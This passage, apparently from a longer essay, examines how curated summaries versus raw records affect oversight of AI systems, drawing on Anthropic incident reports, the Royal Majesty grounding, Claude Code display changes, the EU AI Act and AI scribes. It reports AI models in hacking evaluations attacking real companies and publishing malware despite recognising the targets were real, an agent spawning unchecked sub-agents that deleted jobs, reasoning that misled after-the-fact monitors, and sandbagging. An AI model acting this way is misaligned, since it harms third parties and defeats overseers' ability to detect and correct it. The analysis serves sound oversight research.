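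The case also tests Anthropic's argument, summarised in *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, that sandbagging is unlikely to lead to catastrophe because moderate slowdowns do little harm, severe ones would be apparent, and researchers remain sceptical of what models produce. Somebody noticed this slowdown, which supports the argument, but that person had an idea of how fast the work should go. If the loss of effort had been smaller, or the research had been of a kind nobody had done before, there might have been no reason to open the notebook.

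### One setting for the block and the log

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that check conversations for dangerous requests, to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. When a classifier detects such a request, it can block the exchange and flag it for people to review later.

From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use turned off both the block and the flags for contractors who converse with Anthropic's models to provide feedback. The traffic carrying this setting came from roughly 50,000 people, whom only the outside vendors had vetted, and included 133 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

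The same setting turned off both the block and the flags, so reviewers saw no flags from this traffic, just as they would have if no contractor had asked for anything dangerous. If the setting had turned off only the block, the flags would have kept arriving, and a reviewer could have noticed exchanges that the classifier should have stopped.

The gap affected Anthropic's assessment of the risk. The company published its previous risk report in February 2026, nine months into the gap, without considering the contractor traffic. The August report retroactively raised February's risk rating for known types of biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low".

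However, Anthropic had kept transcripts of the contractors' conversations. After discovering the gap, it had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search them for dangerous requests. Sonnet flagged 62 conversations, not counting deliberate tests of the safeguards, and people who reviewed them found no concerning misuse.

Because the conversations had been retained, people could carry out a check that had never been done. But they read only the 62 conversations that Sonnet chose, so any dangerous exchange it overlooked would still be in the archive, unread. Anthropic could estimate how much Sonnet overlooked by counting how many of the dangerous requests in the deliberate tests Sonnet had flagged.

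Anthropic and Mowshowitz disagree about how much a few missed exchanges would matter. Anthropic argues that someone would need weeks of sustained help to get much closer to a biological weapon, which would give the search many chances to flag something. Mowshowitz thinks an attacker might be stuck on only one or two problems and could solve one of them in a single conversation. Both worry more that similar gaps may exist elsewhere.

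*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends keeping the log running whenever someone turns off a block, and regularly testing safeguards with requests they should catch. These tests would have exposed this gap without anyone reading any conversations, provided the requests went through the contractors' system rather than one where the classifiers were working.

In another of the report's cases, Anthropic had no record to search because it didn't log the employee's use of AI. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. People discovered the problem because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but as ai.rud.is points out, Anthropic has no monitoring record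 that could confirm this.

### Break-ins found by a retrospective review

Anthropic also tests how well its models can hack. In a typical test, the model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside partner built some of these tests, and some of its test environments had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The evaluators and the partner both believed that the tests had no connection to the internet, and Claude's instructions included the same claim.

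Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the transcripts contained. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. A research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped. A reader would not have needed to look for subtle clues, because in all four of its runs Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the system it was attacking was real.

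The earliest of these incidents happened in April 2026, but Anthropic did not find any of them until July. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, saw signs of internet access and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. It had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it could reach had not detected anything.

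The transcripts had therefore gone without adequate review for about three months, but the search took only two days once somebody knew what to look for. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's automated monitor sampled only 0.2% of the type of traffic in which the incidents occurred.

For the July review, Anthropic relied on AI agents to search 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, explains that the search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August because it had to assemble raw records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The missed transcripts contained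 a fourth incident, from January, which anyone who had read only the July account would not have known about.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

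A closer reading also changed Anthropic's explanation. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic then reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did little to change the model's behaviour, although the model stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

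When Anthropic tested new monitors that read reasoning traces after the fact, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the same reasoning misled them into treating the environment as simulated. They caught the other incidents, and separate monitors that block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Someone who looked only at Mythos 5's actions would have seen it trying to pay for a phone number to register an email address, which would be strange in a sealed test.

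People see very little of what Anthropic's monitors process. Mowshowitz reports that researchers manually review about 50 sequences of actions a week, after a second AI stage filters out likely false alarms. In two cases, this stage also removed most of the true alarms. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since extended its monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents. This will catch more only if the filter passes the additional true alarms to the researchers.

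### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

Overseers neglected independent records long before there were AI agents. On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket on its way from Bermuda to Boston, with about 1,500 people aboard. Nobody was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the ship was about 17 miles off course.

The officers' display had shown the ship on its planned track. The position came from a GPS receiver, but the cable to its antenna had come loose within about an hour of departure. The receiver had then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed and cannot detect drift from wind and currents. It signalled the change with a brief alarm and a few small letters on its own screen. For about 34 hours, the main display kept showing a position that looked normal.

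The ship also had a working receiver for Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system. Comparing the Loran-C position with the GPS position would have taken seconds and revealed the error, but the officers didn't do it, and the captain realised the GPS position was wrong only after the ship ran aground.

Other checks also failed. The autopilot compared the GPS position with its own estimate, and the two agreed because both now came from the same heading and speed readings. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar about where he expected one, and mistook it for the buoy that marked the entrance to the shipping lane. The second officer didn't see the next buoy but told the captain that he had. Lookouts reported lights, and later blue and white water ahead, but no one changed course in time.

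The Board blamed the officers' overreliance on the automated equipment, as well as the equipment's design and the training the cruise line had provided. The case shows more directly than the experiments with students that professionals can leave a raw view unused even when lives are at stake. But the display failed because of a loose cable, not because a curator had selected what to show. The check was also much easier than reading an agent's transcripts, since a difference of several miles between two receivers' positions needs little interpretation.

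### Faults that never reach a report

Several of these failures came to light because of a side effect or an outside event: slow progress, missing jobs, another company's disclosure, a ship running aground. In another of the *Risk Report*'s cases, filters that should have kept transcripts of deceptive AI behaviour out of the training data had not worked for several generations of models. Anthropic discovered this while investigating worrying behaviour in a recent model. A similar fault with no visible effects would probably not appear in any report.

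Incident reports also leave out most cases in which someone catches the fault in time. If the engineer at the online shop sees the rewritten refund test in her log and restores it, she has prevented an incident and has little reason to write a report. Faults that leave no record are harder to reconstruct, so the published cases will also tend to be ones in which raw records existed and proved useful. Incident reports therefore cannot establish how often summaries hide faults or how often raw views reveal them.

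The news site btw.media warns that a rate calculated from three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000, would be falsely precise, because the runs differed in model, configuration and opportunity, and four of the six affected runs reached the same organisation. The rate from Anthropic's later search is about one in 120 million, based on four incidents in 481 million transcripts. Broadening the search made the incidents look some 2,500 times rarer, although the models' behaviour had not changed.

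In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office asked which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. Calculating an incident rate would require a defined set of runs, all checked the same way. An AISI test comes closer to meeting that requirement. According to ai.rud.is, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times in late July, with internet access and without the usual safeguards, and models acted against real targets in ten runs, or about 8%. That rate applies only to one challenge under unusual conditions, and AISI might not have reported the test if nothing had gone wrong.

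Companies also choose what to publish. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic redacted one incident in full, even though Claude, in its own review of the report, judged it among the most informative about the model's alignment. METR's outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers also saw a curated account. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither. METR has much wider access for its investigation of the four hacking incidents, including transcripts from outside the period when they occurred.

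In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases that the company considers much less severe, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic has more incidents to report partly because it keeps its transcripts and continues to search them. A company that deleted or never reread its transcripts could have just as many incidents and report none.

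## Product decisions and rules on access to raw records

A company that keeps complete records still decides who can open them and how easily. Changelogs, posts by company staff, evaluators' reports and laws document many of these decisions and the reasons for them, but they rarely show whether access helped anyone catch a fault.

### File names in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to name each file it read as it worked. In early 2026, Anthropic replaced the names with lines such as "Read 3 files" and put the details behind a keyboard shortcut. Claude Code's changelog (Anthropic, 2026) mentions collapsed lines of this kind on 27 January, and developers were arguing about the change by February.

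Developers had used the file names to catch mistakes early. A chief technology officer wrote on the forum Hacker News that files containing the word "payment" can belong to different parts of a business, and that agents looked in the wrong part at least once a day. The first few file names showed whether the agent was looking in the right place. If the agent at the online shop began by opening the payroll code, the engineer could stop it within seconds, but "Read 3 files" would give her no reason to. Another developer asked what anyone was supposed to do with the number of files.

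Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that the full output could quickly become overwhelming. When Claude Code first came out, its model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, but the latest model could run for hours or days. Anthropic's staff had tried the shorter display for over a month, and Cherny said most users preferred it, though he gave no figures. People can also prefer a display without catching more errors. In user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a redesigned display made participants more confident but not meaningfully more accurate.

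Cherny accepted that the design had "missed the mark for a subset of our users", and Anthropic revised Claude Code's verbose mode, which had printed the model's reasoning and other details along with the file names. The new version showed the names and moved most of the rest behind the shortcut Ctrl+O. Some developers still refused to use a mode called "verbose" when they wanted only the names, and Cherny conceded that Anthropic should probably have renamed it. Ctrl+O showed only the last four messages in detail and hid earlier ones behind a second shortcut, because slow terminals struggled to display more.

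A developer who uses a screen reader described the choice as "no information" or "all information" in a reply to Boris Cherny. A screen reader speaks every line of a long printout in order, so a raw view that a sighted overseer can skim in a few seconds can take a screen reader user several minutes.

On 17 February, Anthropic began showing the current file or search pattern beneath the summary line while the agent was working on it. This helps only someone who watches the first few seconds.

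The earlier inequality helps explain why the developers wanted the file names back. A short list of names takes almost no time to read and can reveal a common mistake, so it is worth checking even if the agent is very reliable. A count is just as quick to read but reveals almost nothing. A full printout might reveal more, but it often takes too long to read to be worthwhile. Offering both therefore doesn't make up for the missing list.

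Cherny expects that Anthropic may be able to hide more as models improve. But an engineer who handles payments has more to lose from an error than someone building a personal website, so a single default can't suit both.

The change made the file names harder to see, but Claude Code still recorded its actions in files on the developer's computer. Tessl's *Claude Code hid file access data* describes a new open-source tool for seeing what the agent did. In October, Anthropic made a raw view compulsory when users review recently blocked actions. Claude Code now prevents them from approving an action that they cannot read in full, even if the only obstacle is a short terminal window, though they can still approve a fully visible action without reading it.

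### Summaries in place of reasoning traces

Claude Code's saved files do not contain the model's reasoning in readable form. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, patrick (2026) looked for the reasoning and found no text, only a 600-character encrypted signature to which Anthropic holds the key. Developers can get a summary of the reasoning, but they need an enterprise agreement to see the full trace.

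OpenAI and Google also show users summaries, partly for commercial reasons. Rivals can train their own models on another model's output, a practice called *distillation*, and a reasoning trace is especially useful for this because it contains the steps towards an answer. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, its 2024 introduction to the o1 model, OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the trace. Many commenters on Hacker News assume that Anthropic has the same motive.

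A trace can also contain unsafe material, such as instructions for making a poison that the model writes out before deciding not to provide them. A developer could train the model to keep its traces clean, but the model might then learn to leave its bad intentions out of them too. OpenAI said it wanted to leave traces unpolished so that it could monitor them, and that it did not want to show users the unpolished text. If this reasoning is right, hiding traces from users makes them more informative to the developer's own overseers.

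The most ordinary reason for hiding traces is that they can be very long and few people read them. In April 2026, Cherny explained that Claude Code had stopped showing reasoning by default "since most people don't look at it", and that skipping the reasoning summaries made the tool faster. Users could turn the summaries back on in a settings file.

But a view that few people open can still be valuable to those who do. One developer said that reading the reasoning often revealed an instruction missing from the prompt. Another had written a program that interrupted the agent whenever its reasoning contained the word "pragmatic", which in that developer's experience signalled a poor fix. The program wouldn't work on a summary that used a different word.

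Users who see only a summary also cannot check whether it is faithful to the trace it came from. The engineer can compare it only with what her agent did. In the simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini's trace showed that it meant to interfere without alerting the team. A summary that described Gemini only as "adjusting the data for the training run" would have been true but would have hidden that intent.

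Some commenters think users lose little by seeing a summary instead of the full trace, because the trace is itself an unreliable account of how a model reached its answer. One of them quoted Anthropic research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet used hints but mentioned them only 25% of the time on average. This makes a trace weaker evidence, but it doesn't make a summary more trustworthy. Summarising can lose more information, and only people with the full trace can check whether it has.

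Missing traces can also make faults harder to diagnose. In spring 2026, benvanik used Claude to analyse 6,852 of his own session files, which contained 234,760 actions. His analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), linked a fall in the quality of Claude Code's work to the period when Anthropic began hiding the reasoning. Cherny replied that the change affected only the display, and that the missing reasoning text in the files had probably influenced the analysis.

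Users were right that something had gone wrong. Anthropic traced their complaints to three changes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026): a different default for how much the model reasoned, an optimisation that dropped some of its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be less wordy. Hiding the reasoning was not one of them, but two of the three concerned reasoning that users could no longer see, so full traces might have helped users find the real problem sooner.

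Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report from workshops in London in May, where some developers complained of feeling pushed out of the programming process. Cat Wu, Claude Code's head of product, told Bloomberg that the system was "incredibly secure". Even if it is, security doesn't help a developer explain why her agent made a particular change.

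### Fuller access for outside evaluators

A developer that won't publish its model's reasoning traces can still let an independent evaluator read them. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. METR left some of the longer extracts from the traces out of its public report, but Sato, who answered readers' questions about the evaluation, wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

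Evaluators who see both versions of a document can also check a company's redactions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other nonpublic evidence. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed what Anthropic had removed from the public version.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

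The next major assessment showed that much of that evidence could still be missing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for the work for free.

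In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

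METR could say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic has a commercial reason to withhold both good and bad evidence, so readers can infer much less from these gaps than the engineer could from a missing load-test score.

The assessment still revealed information that the public could not have found. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

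The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR chooses what to include in its account and Anthropic can remove parts of it, so readers still get a curated view. This is better than relying on Anthropic alone, because METR has different incentives and can say when something important is missing. Evaluators can also test a company's oversight directly. METR's *Updates* describe a three-week exercise in which a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They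 found several new vulnerabilities that they would have been unlikely to find by reading a summary of how the system worked.

### Privacy and user conversations

Privacy is a better reason than competition for keeping some raw records from overseers. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and they may not expect an employee to read what they wrote. Summaries let a company study how people use its model while exposing fewer of these conversations.

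*Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built by Anthropic. An AI summarises conversations, groups similar ones and writes a description of each group without personal details. The system drops groups that come from too few people, since a description of a very small group could identify someone, but this also removes rare events. If only one person in a million asks for help with a weapon, that request may never appear as a group of its own.

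A court had to weigh privacy against access to raw records in the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. The publishers wanted a whole sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, but OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant ones, partly to protect its users. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The order prevented OpenAI from selecting which of these conversations the publishers saw. But removing names doesn't guarantee anonymity, because people can identify themselves through what they describe.

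Privacy is a good reason to limit how many records people read, who reads them and what personal details they see, but a much weaker reason to let the curator choose the records. If the engineer reads 150 randomly chosen refunds with customers' names hidden, she sees far less personal information than if she reads all 10,000, and the curator has no influence over which ones she sees.

Deleting records protects privacy more completely, but it also prevents later checks. After its safeguards failed, Anthropic could search the contractors' conversations only because it had kept them.

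### Logs and oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. The online shop's coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a tool that sorts job applicants generally would.

Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, but for most systems the article does not list what the logs must contain. Systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features are an exception, and must record, among other things, the input data that led to a match. The article does not require this for searches that found no match, so an overseer might be able to review each false match but not the cases where the system missed someone.

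Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. A provider could try to meet this last requirement with a warning, but warnings alone did not stop participants in the Berlin experiments from following wrong diagnoses.

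Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor how the systems work, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If the supplier controls the logs instead, Article 19 requires the supplier to keep them, so an employer could hold no logs and still comply with its own duty to keep them.

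None of the three articles explicitly requires a raw view. Article 14 could be read to imply one for some systems, because a recruiter who sees only the applicants a tool selected cannot tell whether it wrongly rejected others. A supplier might answer that regular tests or statistics on rejected applicants are enough. Article 14 allows both readings. Even if a log is kept under Article 12, the recruiter may not be able to open it.

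The closest thing to a compulsory cross-check also applies to remote biometric identification. In most cases, an organisation cannot act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This guards against false matches but not missed ones.

These duties do not apply yet, so nobody can say how regulators will interpret them. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Digital Services Act's rules on feeds without profiling already apply.

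### Verification of AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the clinical note. Guidance on these tools relies mainly on the clinician to catch mistakes. In its 2025 guidance on ambient scribing, NHS England expects clinicians to review the output before using it. Ahpra, the Australian regulator of health practitioners, says practitioners must apply human judgment to AI output and remain responsible for the care they provide.

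Checking a draft straight after an appointment is easier than checking an agent's overnight work, because the clinician was there. Her memory is a record that the AI did not select, so she may notice that the note omits an allergy. But memory fades, especially after a full day of appointments, and reading the draft first may change what she remembers. Clinicians in the Romanian survey also reported that they don't check every draft.

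A recording would allow a further check, if it still exists. In *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things no one ever said* (2024), Burke and Schellmann of the Associated Press reported that the medical company Nabla deleted the original audio for "data safety reasons". Its tool was based on Whisper, an OpenAI transcription model that sometimes invents text. Comparing the AI-written note with Whisper's transcript might not reveal an invented sentence, because the transcript is also AI-generated and could contain the same sentence. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the reporters, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."

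A hospital could reduce the privacy risk by keeping each recording only until the clinician signs the note. The clinician could then check the draft against the recording, but a doctor who suspected an omission months later could not.
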